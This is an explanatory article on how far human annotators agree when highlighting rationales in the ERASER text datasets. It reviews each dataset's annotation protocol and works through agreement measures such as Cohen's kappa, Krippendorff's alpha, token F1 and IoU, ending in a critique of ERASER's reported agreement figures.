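# Agreement between human annotators on highlighted rationales in ERASER-style text datasets

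## What annotators were asked to highlight

Researchers in natural language processing train and test many of their systems on texts that human annotators have labelled. A label is the category a text belongs to, such as positive or negative for a film review, or true or false for a claim. In some datasets, annotators also highlight the part of the text that justifies the label, which is called the rationale. Two annotators who agree that a review is negative may still highlight different words. Anyone who treats the highlights as the right answer needs to know how often this happens and why.

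Take this short review, with the label "positive":

> The plot makes no sense and the ending drags. Still, the two leads are wonderful, and I laughed all the way through. Go and see it.

It has 31 tokens, if each word and each punctuation mark counts as one. A token is the smallest unit an annotator can mark. Suppose one annotator highlights "Go and see it" and stops. Those four tokens are a sufficient rationale: they are enough on their own to justify the label, though other evidence exists. A second annotator highlights "the two leads are wonderful", "I laughed all the way through" and "Go and see it", 15 tokens in all. That is a comprehensive rationale, because it includes all the evidence for the label in the text. (The complaints about the plot stay unmarked, since they count against "positive".)

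A third annotator might highlight only "I laughed all the way through", which is also sufficient but shares no token with the first annotator's choice. So two careful annotators told to mark enough evidence can both follow the instruction without overlapping at all. An instruction to mark all the evidence leaves less room for this, but annotators can still differ over what counts as evidence and whether "Still" belongs to the phrase after it.

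In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected rationales to help train classifiers by hinting at which words in a long review account for its label. Later researchers also used human rationales to score models' explanations by how closely the two matched.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven existing English datasets into one format and released them as the *ERASER* benchmark. Seven teams had built these datasets for different purposes, each with its own annotation protocol. A protocol covers the instructions, the unit of text to highlight, the interface, the choice of annotators, and whether annotators know the label before they highlight.

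| Dataset | Question to settle | Unit marked | Who marked | Label known first? | Tokens per text | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Words and phrases | One of the dataset's authors | Yes | 774 | 9.4% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Words | Crowd workers | Yes | 16 | 27.3% |
| CoS-E | Which answer does common sense favour? | Words in the question | Crowd workers | Yes | 28 | 26.6% |
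| MultiRC | Is this answer about a paragraph correct? | Sentences | Crowd workers who wrote the questions | They wrote the answer | 303 | 17.4% |
| FEVER | Does Wikipedia support or refute a claim? | Sentences | A trained team | No | 327 | 20.0% |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | Snippets of any length | Medical doctors | No | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Is the answer yes or no? | One passage | One annotator per question | No | 3,583 | 6.6% |

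The last two columns come from DeYoung and colleagues. The lengths are averages over the whole public release, and the shares are for the training sets. The column on who marked the texts lists the original annotators, but for three of the datasets DeYoung and colleagues hired other people to mark some of the texts again.

### Words and phrases

The film reviews are the oldest of the seven datasets. Zaidan and colleagues started from 2,000 reviews on the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. Earlier researchers had kept only reviews with a rather high or rather low rating, so the overall verdict is usually clear. But most reviews mix praise, criticism and description, and a mostly critical review can end in a recommendation.

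One of the three authors read 1,800 of the reviews, knowing each one's label, and put the supporting words and phrases in bold type. The guidelines discouraged searching for every possible rationale. This author marked an average of 8.55 rationales per review, and DeYoung and colleagues counted about eight tokens per rationale in the training set. Zaidan and colleagues used the remaining 200 reviews to test their classifiers, and this author did not mark them. DeYoung and colleagues later hired two other people to mark them. A model trained on ERASER's film-review rationales therefore learns one person's marking habits and is tested against the marks of two others, who worked under different instructions.

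e-SNLI has far shorter texts and far more annotators. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, took the pairs and labels from an existing corpus and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential for the label. They then wrote an explanation, a free-text statement of why the label holds, which is a separate thing from the rationale.

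The interface enforced a different rule for each label:

- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral, they could highlight words in the hypothesis only.

Camburu and colleagues imposed the neutral rule to stress that the relation runs one way and to keep workers from confusing the two sentences. In one of their neutral pairs, the premise describes a child in a swing with a dark-haired woman behind her, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The premise does not establish that the woman is the mother or that the child is her daughter. A worker could highlight "mother" and "daughter" in the hypothesis but not "woman" or "child" in the premise, even though the mismatch lies between the two sentences. Every annotator leaves the premise of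 a neutral pair blank because the software blocks highlighting there. If an agreement score counts those blank tokens, part of the agreement comes from the software.

Other rules affected how much workers highlighted. Workers had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, in their explanation. Each extra highlight therefore tended to make the explanation harder to write, which gave workers a reason to highlight little. Camburu and colleagues also steered workers towards the non-obvious parts of a pair and away from words that the hypothesis simply repeats from the premise. For entailment, they asked workers to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not contain. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they encouraged workers to name every element but accepted an explanation that named one, so one worker could have dealt only with "mother" and another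 only with "daughter", and both would have passed.

Camburu and colleagues collected one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, from 6,325 workers. Their paper reports an average of 860 explanations per worker, which cannot be right, because that would total over five million explanations and the corpus required only about 600,000. An average of about 100 fits better. This matters a little for studying marking habits, since 100 short pairs show less of one person's style than 860 would.

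CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, used a procedure similar to e-SNLI's. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave Mechanical Turk workers a multiple-choice question and its correct answer. The workers highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, then wrote an explanation. They had to highlight something before moving on, and one worker handled each question. Rajani and colleagues noticed that many workers explained the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. This reasoning could not be recorded in highlights because workers could not mark the wrong answers.

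### Sentences and passages

In the other four datasets, annotators mostly marked larger pieces of text. This avoids many small disagreements about where a phrase begins, but a disagreement over a single sentence can change twenty or thirty tokens at once.

MultiRC tests reading comprehension on paragraphs from seven kinds of source, including news, fiction and school science books. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, wanted questions that no single sentence can answer. They showed each paragraph to five Mechanical Turk workers, who each wrote three to five questions. For each question, the worker also gave a correct answer and the numbers of the sentences needed to reach it, which form the rationale. Khashabi and colleagues dropped any question that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four.

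They then tested the remaining questions by pairing each one with each of its listed sentences and asking at least three workers per pair whether that sentence alone was enough to answer. They kept a question only if the majority said no for every pair. This is a good check that the questions need several sentences, but a weaker check on the rationale, because it covers only the sentences the question writer listed and not any the writer overlooked.

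Three workers per question then wrote the answer options, giving as many correct and incorrect ones as they could think of. The rationale therefore belongs to the question and predates most of the options. DeYoung and colleagues made each option a separate item labeled "true" or "false" and attached the question's sentences to every item.

In one of Khashabi and colleagues' examples, the question is what human children learn by playing games and sports. The correct options include following rules and working together, and one wrong option is "hunting skills", which the paragraph mentions in connection with big cats. An annotator justifying "false" for hunting skills might well highlight the sentence about cats, which would not help justify "true" for following rules. ERASER has one set of sentences for both options. A later annotator who marks the evidence for a single option is therefore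 doing a slightly different task from the question writer, and they could disagree on some sentences without either making a mistake.

BoolQ is a different case again, because its makers did not set out to collect rationales at all. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, gathered yes/no questions that people had typed into Google and gave each one to an annotator with a Wikipedia article. The annotator first decided whether the question was a good one, then looked for a passage with enough information to answer it, and last marked "yes" or "no". The passage came before the label. (DeYoung and colleagues describe the questions as generated from the passages, but the people who typed them had seen no passage.)

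The chosen passages average 108 tokens, and the annotator marked nothing smaller inside them. Clark and colleagues published each question with its passage and left out the rest of the article, partly because, they say, different paragraphs may give conflicting answers. An article can evidently contain several passages that bear on a question, but the dataset records only one. Three of the paper's authors checked 110 of the yes/no answers, found 90% correct, and on that basis decided to use a single annotator per question. They did not test whether a second person would have picked the same passage.

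To use BoolQ as a rationale dataset, DeYoung and colleagues needed the full articles, with each passage marked as the rationale. Clark and colleagues had not kept the article versions or the collection dates, so DeYoung and colleagues searched the Wikipedia archive of 20 December 2018 for the text most similar to each published passage. They scored similarity by edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one string into another, and dropped every question whose best match scored below 90 out of 100. This left about 10,700 of the roughly 12,600 questions in the parts of BoolQ they used. The rationale in ERASER's BoolQ therefore closely matches the passage the annotator chose, but the article around it may differ from the one the annotator read.

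Evidence Inference has the longest texts, which are full reports of clinical trials. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) hired 16 medical doctors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and split them at random into three groups. Ten wrote prompts, each naming a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome, and supplied an answer with a supporting snippet. Three others answered the same prompts independently and marked their own snippets. The last three checked the results and rejected 7.1% of the snippets. Most prompts should therefore have two independent expert rationales, which is rare in these datasets. Lehman and colleagues computed agreement on the answers but not on the snippets.

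### Which rationales are comprehensive

DeYoung and colleagues say that a rationale is sufficient by definition but may or may not be comprehensive. They list four of the seven datasets (FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI) as more or less comprehensive as they stand. For the other three, they had new annotators mark all the evidence in some or all of the test texts. The original annotation protocols only partly support listing the first four as comprehensive.

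FEVER is the clearest problem. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had trained annotators decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim and, in the same step, select the sentences that show it. They advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim and told them to keep looking for relevant sentences to the end of the page. But where a sentence needed support from elsewhere, they asked for the minimal amount, and for only the first entry if several were equally good.

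Thorne and colleagues then gave 1% of the claims to expert annotators with no suggested time limit and told them to find every possible piece of evidence. Of the evidence the ordinary annotators had chosen, 95% was also in the experts' selection, but they had found only 72% of what the experts selected. Many of the gaps came from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a report on a competition that used the data, attributes the gaps to a trade-off between speed and completeness. The organisers had people judge any new evidence that the competing systems found, and added it to the test set.

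Some of the missing evidence may have been on other Wikipedia pages. DeYoung and colleagues removed claims whose evidence spans more than one page, so the rationales in ERASER could be more than 72% complete, though nobody has shown that they are comprehensive.

There is not much more reason to think the highlights in the other three datasets are complete. The MultiRC writers listed the sentences needed to answer, so if a paragraph gives the same fact twice, one mention is enough. In CoS-E, workers could submit the form with a single highlighted word. e-SNLI required completeness for entailment, where workers fell short most often. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found error rates of 7% for neutral pairs, 9% for contradictions and about 20% for entailment. They attribute the entailment errors to workers who gave one argument when several were needed. They graded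 the explanations rather than the highlights, but workers had to build the explanations from their highlights, so the highlights probably have the same gaps.

If the first annotator marked only a sufficient rationale and the second tried to mark all the evidence, the second will look wrong in any later comparison wherever the first stopped early.

### What the dataset makers left out

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked which details of the annotation process had been published for each of the seven datasets. They used the later round of annotation commissioned by DeYoung and colleagues for the film reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, and the original papers for the other four. The table below follows theirs and adds details from the dataset papers.

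| Round of marking | Choice of annotators | Pay | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, second round | Two fluent English speakers, after a comparison on six reviews | $8.50 an hour | Not published |
| Evidence Inference, second round | Four medical professionals who had passed a pilot | About $13 an article | Not published |
| BoolQ, second round | Mechanical Turk workers in five English-speaking countries, with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98% | $1.50 a text | Not published |
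| CoS-E | Not published | Not published | Published |
| e-SNLI | Not published | Not published | Published |
| MultiRC | Question writers from countries where English is the major language | None found by Chiang and Lee | Published |
| FEVER | Native speakers of US English, trained by the authors or by experienced annotators | Not published | Published |

Chiang and Lee leave the entry for annotator selection blank for both MultiRC and FEVER. The entries above show that this is too harsh, though neither dataset's paper explains how individual annotators were selected.

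Otherwise, no dataset has both public instructions and a good description of its workers. The published instructions also vary in detail. Thorne and colleagues print pages of guidelines with worked examples, while Rajani and colleagues give only a short description and the question they put to workers.

Pay can also matter. The BoolQ workers in the second round took 21 minutes on average, so they earned a little over $4 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues say they hadn't expected the task to take so long or intended the rate to be so low. What they published doesn't show whether the low pay made anyone careless.

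The missing instructions are the more serious gap, because ERASER's agreement figures for film reviews and BoolQ come from this second round. DeYoung and colleagues wanted annotators to mark all the supporting evidence, but they do not print the instructions or say whether annotators saw the label before they began.

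## How agreement between two highlighters is calculated

Most agreement scores represent each annotator's highlights as a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every token the annotator marked and a 0 for every other token. The score then compares the two annotators' rows for the same text token by token.

Take a film review of 100 tokens, in five sentences of 20 tokens each. Annotator A marks tokens 24–28 and 64–68, which makes two phrases and 10 tokens. Annotator B marks tokens 25–34 and 65–74, which makes two phrases and 20 tokens. They share eight tokens:

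| | B marked it | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| A marked it | $a = 8$ | $b = 2$ |
| A did not | $c = 12$ | $d = 78$ |

The common scores for highlights are all combinations of these four counts and their total, $N = 100$.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, also called observed agreement, is the share of tokens on which the two rows match:

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N} = \frac{8+78}{100} = 0.86$$

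Most of that 0.86 comes from the 78 tokens that neither annotator marked. If A and B had each marked 10 tokens and shared none of them, raw agreement would still be 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck. A marks 10% of the review and B marks 20%. If each scattered marks at random at those rates, they would both mark 2% of the tokens (0.1 × 0.2) and both skip 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Their expected agreement, $P_e$, is therefore 0.74:

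$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.46$$

Kappa is 1 when the two rows are identical, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when agreement is below chance. The pair who marked 10 tokens each and shared none would get −0.11.

*Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* reports almost the same numbers on real data. Experts checked health websites against a code of conduct, and on one criterion they agreed 79.63% of the time, with a kappa of −0.113. The paper attributes the low kappa to one answer being much more common than the other, and concludes that kappa is the wrong statistic for that criterion. That may be fair for websites, where "meets the criterion" and "does not" are both informative answers. For highlights, the low kappa is correct, because two people who mark no tokens in common agree only on what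 to skip.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It pools the two rows into $n = 200$ judgements, of which $n_1 = 30$ are 1s and $n_0 = 170$ are 0s. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from this pool differ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{b+c}{N} = 0.14, \qquad D_e = \frac{2\,n_1 n_0}{n(n-1)} = 0.256$$

This gives an alpha of 0.45. The two coefficients stay close as long as the annotators mark similar amounts. If B marks 60 tokens, including all 10 of A's, kappa is 0.14 but alpha is −0.09. Kappa measures how far the annotators' overlap exceeds what their individual marking rates predict, while alpha treats the difference between those rates as part of the disagreement. Alpha also works for any number of annotators.

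### Token F1, IoU and overlapping phrases

Token F1 and intersection over union leave out the 78 blank tokens altogether. To get F1, treat A's rationale as the reference and score B against it. Precision is the share of B's tokens that A also marked (8 of 20, or 0.40), and recall is the share of A's tokens that B found (8 of 10, or 0.80). F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{16}{30} = 0.53$$

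If B is the reference instead, precision and recall swap values and F1 stays the same. F1 therefore works for comparing two annotators when there is no reason to treat either one as more correct.

IoU divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that at least one annotator marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{a}{a+b+c} = \frac{8}{22} = 0.36$$

On a single text, IoU always equals $F_1/(2 - F_1)$, so the two scores always rank pairs of annotators in the same order. An IoU of 0.36 in one paper and an $F_1$ of 0.53 in another can describe the same marks.

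A looser method counts phrases instead of tokens, and two phrases match if they share at least one token. Agreement is the percentage of A's phrases that match one of B's. Zaidan and colleagues used a rule of this kind in 2007. Both of A's phrases match one of B's, so agreement is 100%. It would also be 100% if B had highlighted the whole review.

DeYoung and colleagues use a stricter version to score models' highlights against human ones. A phrase matches only if its IoU with a human phrase is more than 0.5, and they calculate F1 from the matches. In the example, each of A's phrases shares 4 tokens with its counterpart, and the two phrases together cover 11 tokens, so their IoU is 0.36. Neither of A's phrases matches, so the score is 0%, compared with 100% under the looser version.

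### When one annotator marks more than the other

If A's two phrases instead lie entirely inside B's, the annotators differ only on the 10 extra tokens that B marks. Raw agreement rises to 0.90 and kappa to 0.62. These are the highest values possible when A marks 10 tokens and B marks 20, because no other arrangement has more overlap.

*Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives kappa for rows nested in this way. With $b = 0$:

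$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2ad}{ad + (a+c)(c+d)} = \frac{2 \times 10 \times 80}{10 \times 80 + 20 \times 90} = 0.62$$

The ceiling drops from 0.77 if B marks 15 tokens to 0.29 if B marks 40, and to 0 if B marks the whole review. The ceiling for F1 is slightly higher, at 0.67 when B marks 20 tokens and 0.40 when B marks 40.

This matters for the difference between sufficient and comprehensive rationales. In the 31-token film review, one annotator marked only "Go and see it" and another marked those four tokens and 11 more. Kappa is 0.27, although they agree on the label and on all four tokens the first annotator marked.

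Kappa can also be low because annotators highlight different passages, even when their rationales are similar in length. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023), two experts in human rights law read the facts of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether the court would find that a state had violated a given article of the human rights convention, and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. One marked 485 words on average and the other 373, out of an average of 2,764. If the shorter rationale always lay inside the longer one, those averages would allow a kappa of about 0.85, but the actual mean was 0.24. The amounts marked varied a great deal, so the averages hide larger gaps in individual cases, but most of the shortfall probably comes from the experts choosing different passages.

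### Text length, sentences and stop words

The score can also change with the counting method, even if both annotators' highlights stay the same. The table shows the example's score under different methods, with the nested rationales in the last row for comparison.

| Version of the example | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first marked, 100 tokens | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
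| Same marks in a 25-token text | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Same marks in a 50-token text | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Same marks in a 1,000-token text | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Half of all tokens are stop words, set to 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Marks extended to whole sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's phrases moved inside B's | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

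The first four rows differ only in how much unmarked text surrounds the highlights. In a 25-token text, A marks 40% and B marks 80%, so chance alone would give them eight shared tokens, which is exactly what they have. In a long text the same eight would be very unlikely to arise by luck, and kappa rises. It doesn't rise forever, which is easier to see after rewriting kappa in terms of the four counts:

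$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

As $d$ grows, the terms without it stop mattering, $d$ cancels from top and bottom, and what remains is $2a/(2a+b+c)$. That is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, pointed out this limit for tasks such as marking phrases, where researchers often have no definite count of negative cases. They showed that the average F1 between pairs of experts can stand in for kappa there. (F1 between two annotators has another name in the medical literature, positive specific agreement.)

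The substitution works much better for some ERASER datasets than for others. In Evidence Inference, rationales take up 1.3% of the text. If A and B marked that share on average, kappa would be 0.53, the same as F1. At e-SNLI's 27.3%, kappa would be 0.38. F1 also overstates agreement in short, heavily marked texts. An annotator who highlights every word of an e-SNLI pair would get an F1 of about 0.43 against one who marked 27.3% of it. Kappa would be 0, which seems more appropriate because the first annotator made no choices about what to highlight.

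Counting whole sentences has the largest effect in the table. A's and B's phrases fall in the same two sentences, the second and the fourth, so the two rationales become identical when the marks are extended to the sentence boundaries. But this result is sensitive to punctuation. If the reviewer had typed a full stop instead of a comma near the end of B's second phrase, the review would have six sentences, B would have touched three of them, and kappa over sentences would fall from 1 to 0.67.

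Xu and colleagues gave a word a 1 only if the expert had marked it and it was not on a list of stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Every stop word therefore stayed in the row as a 0 for both experts, which counts as agreement. If half the tokens in each cell of the example are stop words, this raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.50, while deleting the stop words from the rows would leave it at 0.46. Either treatment could raise kappa further if the annotators disagree mostly about stop words at the edges of phrases. Removing those disagreements is a sensible reason to use either one, but the resulting kappa is not directly comparable with one calculated over all tokens.

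### Averaging over many texts

Researchers who have more than one text must also decide whether to pool all the tokens and calculate a single kappa, or calculate kappa for each text and take the mean.

Averaging kappa over texts and pooling all the tokens can give very different results. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 tokens in one 100-token text and share 1, then each mark 90 in a second 100-token text and share 81. Both overlaps are exactly the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for each text and the mean is 0. When the texts are pooled, each annotator has marked 100 of 200 tokens, and kappa is 0.64. It is above 0 only because both annotators marked more of the second text than the first. This is an extreme case, since few real texts are 90% rationale. If they each marked 50 tokens in the second text and shared 25, the pooled kappa would be 0.19 and the mean would still be 0.

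The mean of per-text kappas is sensitive to single marks when texts are short. In a 16-token sentence pair, two annotators who mark four tokens each and share three get a kappa of 0.67. If the second annotator moved the one mismatched mark to match the first's, kappa would be 1. These jumps average out over thousands of pairs, but not over a few dozen.

Empty rationales also cause problems for kappa. If only one annotator marks nothing, kappa is 0 however much the other marks. If both mark nothing, raw and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Xu and colleagues ran into this when they scored 76 combinations of a case and an article. In six of them one expert found nothing relevant, and in three of those six the other expert found nothing either. Their highest score is 0.56, so those three combinations can't have counted as full agreement, although both experts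 had reached the same conclusion about the text.

DeYoung and colleagues report a standard deviation beside each of ERASER's agreement figures, which suggests that they calculated agreement for each text and then averaged the results. For several datasets, they compared each annotator with the majority vote instead of with another annotator, which raises the figures.

### Highlighted phrases and independent tokens

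Kappa estimates chance agreement as if annotators decided on each token separately, but their decisions on neighboring tokens are linked. For example, an annotator who has marked "the two leads are" is unlikely to stop before "wonderful".

Suppose A marks one unbroken phrase of 10 tokens and B marks one of 20, each starting at a random point in the 100-token review. (Joining the end of the review to the beginning makes every starting point equally likely.) The average overlap is two tokens, the same as for scattered tokens, so kappa's correction is right on average. But the overlap varies much more with unbroken phrases. The chance of sharing eight or more tokens is 15 in 100, compared with about 1 in 42,000 for scattered tokens, because phrases that overlap at all tend to share many tokens.

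A kappa of 0.46 could easily be luck on a single review, but not as the mean over several hundred reviews. A formula that counts 100 tokens as 100 observations will give a margin of error that is much too narrow, because A and B each made only a handful of decisions. Resampling whole texts instead of tokens is a safer way to estimate the margin.

Annotators' habits about where to highlight are a worse problem, because averaging doesn't remove them. Film reviews often end with a verdict, and two annotators who marked the last sentence of every review without reading any of it would get a perfect kappa. The formula doesn't discount this agreement because it calculates chance as if every token in the text were equally likely to be marked.

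### Coefficients built for phrases

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, also developed coefficients for unitizing, his term for coders choosing the units of a text themselves. He proposed the first in 1995, but its complexity discouraged people from using it. He published a simpler one in 2013 and withdrew it after a French research group found that it missed some differences. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) presents the replacements, two of which apply to rationales.

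One of these coefficients measures how reliably coders separate relevant text from irrelevant text. For two annotators it can be written with the same symbols as ordinary alpha:

$$_{|u}\alpha = 1 - \left(n - \frac{S}{n}\right)\frac{b+c}{n_1 n_0}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the marked phrases, plus the number of unmarked tokens in both rows. Krippendorff uses the squares to remove pairings of a phrase with itself from the expected agreement, because a phrase can't match itself by chance. A's two phrases are 5 tokens long and B's two are 10, so $S$ is 25 + 25 + 100 + 100 + 170 = 420, and the coefficient is 0.457. If every phrase were one token long, $S/n$ would be 1 and the formula would give ordinary alpha, which is 0.454. Allowing for phrases therefore barely changes the coefficient for rationales of this length.

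His other coefficient for relevant text, written $_U\alpha$, ignores the stretches that both coders left blank and compares phrases where they meet. The mismatch between two overlapping phrases is the number of tokens that belong to only one of them. For both pairs in the example this is 7. (A phrase that meets only blank text counts as a mismatch of twice its length.) The expected mismatch comes from sliding the phrases past each other at random, and for highlights without categories it reduces to the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths:

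$$_U\alpha = 1 - \frac{7}{250/30} = 0.16$$

That is far below 0.46, for the same marks. If A's phrases lay inside B's, the coefficient would be 0.40. This coefficient makes sense if the phrases themselves matter, as when a researcher wants to count arguments in a text. For most rationale datasets, which are meant to show which words support the label, it seems too harsh on annotators who find the same evidence but stop in different places. Krippendorff, Mathet and Bouvry (2016) developed this family of coefficients further in *On the reliability of unitizing textual continua*.

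Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015) took another route with a measure called gamma. It first decides which of A's phrases corresponds to which of B's, and leaves a phrase unpaired if it has no good partner. To find the cost of pairing two phrases, add the distance between their starting points to the distance between their end points, divide by their combined length, and square the result. In the example the starts are 1 token apart and the ends 6, so each pair costs (7/15)², or 0.22. An unpaired phrase costs 1. Gamma uses the pairing with the lowest total cost, then compares that cost with the average for randomly rearranged annotations:

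$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed cost}}{\text{expected cost}}$$

Gamma cannot be calculated from the four token counts alone, because its expected disorder is estimated by simulation. But its pairing of highlights shows whether two annotators found the same evidence and marked different boundaries, or found different evidence. Token-level kappa does not distinguish these cases.

F1 works for phrases as well as tokens, and the case against kappa is stronger for phrases. GATE's *Appendix F*, part of the manual for a text-annotation program, advises against using kappa for named entities such as people and places, because it is hard to count what the annotators left unmarked. A 100-token text contains 5,050 possible unbroken phrases, and an annotator who marks two of them has not considered and rejected the other 5,048. *F-measure* (2025), a tutorial on a psychotherapy statistics site, avoids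 the problem by counting passages as matched if they overlap and unmatched if they don't. Kappa can still be used for rationales at the token level, where the number of unmarked tokens is known, although its value depends heavily on the length of the text.

### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, two statisticians who published it in 1977. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* gives the bands as follows:

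| Kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Each patient was a separate case with one diagnosis from each neurologist. Researchers have since applied the scale to tasks that look quite different, including marking stretches of a continuous record. In *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease*, for instance, experts marked short bursts of brain activity in sleep recordings, and the paper uses the same kind of labels for their kappas.

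DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement on ERASER's rationales as "substantial or better". For highlights, though, the label depends partly on the length of the text and the method of counting. A and B's marks show fair agreement in a 50-token review, moderate agreement in a 100-token review, and perfect agreement if whole sentences are counted. If one annotator marks 10 of 100 tokens and the other marks 20, their agreement cannot be "almost perfect", even if the 20 include all 10.

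Researchers sometimes rate agreement lower than the scale's labels suggest. Xu and colleagues report a mean of 0.24, which is "fair" on the scale, but they call their experts' agreement weak. In an invented example of Krippendorff's, the coefficient for overlapping phrases is between 0.49 and 0.62, depending on how it treats the categories. Those values are moderate or substantial on the scale, but he writes that such data "would not be acceptable by any standard".

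## What the ERASER agreement figures show

DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between human annotators for six of the seven datasets and describe it as "substantial or better". The number after each ± is a standard deviation.

| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 ± 0.194 | 0.617 ± 0.227 | 0.647 ± 0.260 | 0.726 ± 0.217 | 3 | 199 |
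| Film reviews | 0.712 ± 0.135 | 0.799 ± 0.138 | 0.693 ± 0.153 | 0.989 ± 0.102 | 2 | 96 |
| FEVER | 0.854 ± 0.196 | 0.871 ± 0.197 | 0.931 ± 0.205 | 0.855 ± 0.198 | 2 | 24 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 ± 0.268 | 0.749 ± 0.265 | 0.695 ± 0.284 | 0.910 ± 0.259 | 2 | 99 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 ± 0.308 | 0.654 ± 0.317 | 0.626 ± 0.319 | 0.792 ± 0.371 | 2 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 ± 0.162 | 0.799 ± 0.130 | 0.812 ± 0.154 | 0.853 ± 0.124 | 3 | 9,807 |
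| Evidence Inference | – | – | – | – | – | – |

On the Landis and Koch scale, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61, so BoolQ and CoS-E only just qualify, and sampling error alone could put either below that threshold. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. The intervals are 0.59 to 0.65 for BoolQ, 0.56 to 0.68 for CoS-E, and 0.77 to 0.94 for FEVER, based on 24 claims. The e-SNLI interval is less than 0.01 wide.

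The standard deviations are also large. In CoS-E, a question one standard deviation below the mean has a kappa of 0.31, which is only "fair".

A bigger problem is that the rows measure different things. For BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included that annotator, which raises the scores considerably. For MultiRC, FEVER and CoS-E, members of their team marked some texts and compared the result with the existing rationales, a method that has different weaknesses.

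### Comparing annotators with their own majority

Suppose three annotators each mark 10 tokens of a 100-token text. All three mark the same five, and each marks five more that nobody else does. Any two of them share five tokens, each has five the other lacks, and both skip 85:

$$P_o = 0.90, \qquad P_e = 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.08}{0.18} = 0.44, \qquad F_1 = \frac{10}{20} = 0.50$$

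The majority rationale consists of the five shared tokens. Against it, each annotator has five extra tokens and misses none:

$$P_o = 0.95, \qquad P_e = 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.86, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.09}{0.14} = 0.64, \qquad F_1 = \frac{10}{15} = 0.67$$

The highlights are the same, but agreement has gone from "moderate" to "substantial".

In this example the rise comes from filtering. The majority vote removes every token that only one person marked, so only the annotator's own odd choices lower the score, whereas both people's odd choices lower it when two annotators are compared. A second cause is that each annotator's marks help decide the majority they are scored against. If three people each mark 100 tokens at random in a 1,000-token text, any two of them will share about 10 tokens, and their kappa will be about 0. About 28 tokens will get two or more votes, and each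 annotator will have marked about 19 of those 28, because their own mark counts as a vote. Each annotator's kappa against the majority is then 0.26.

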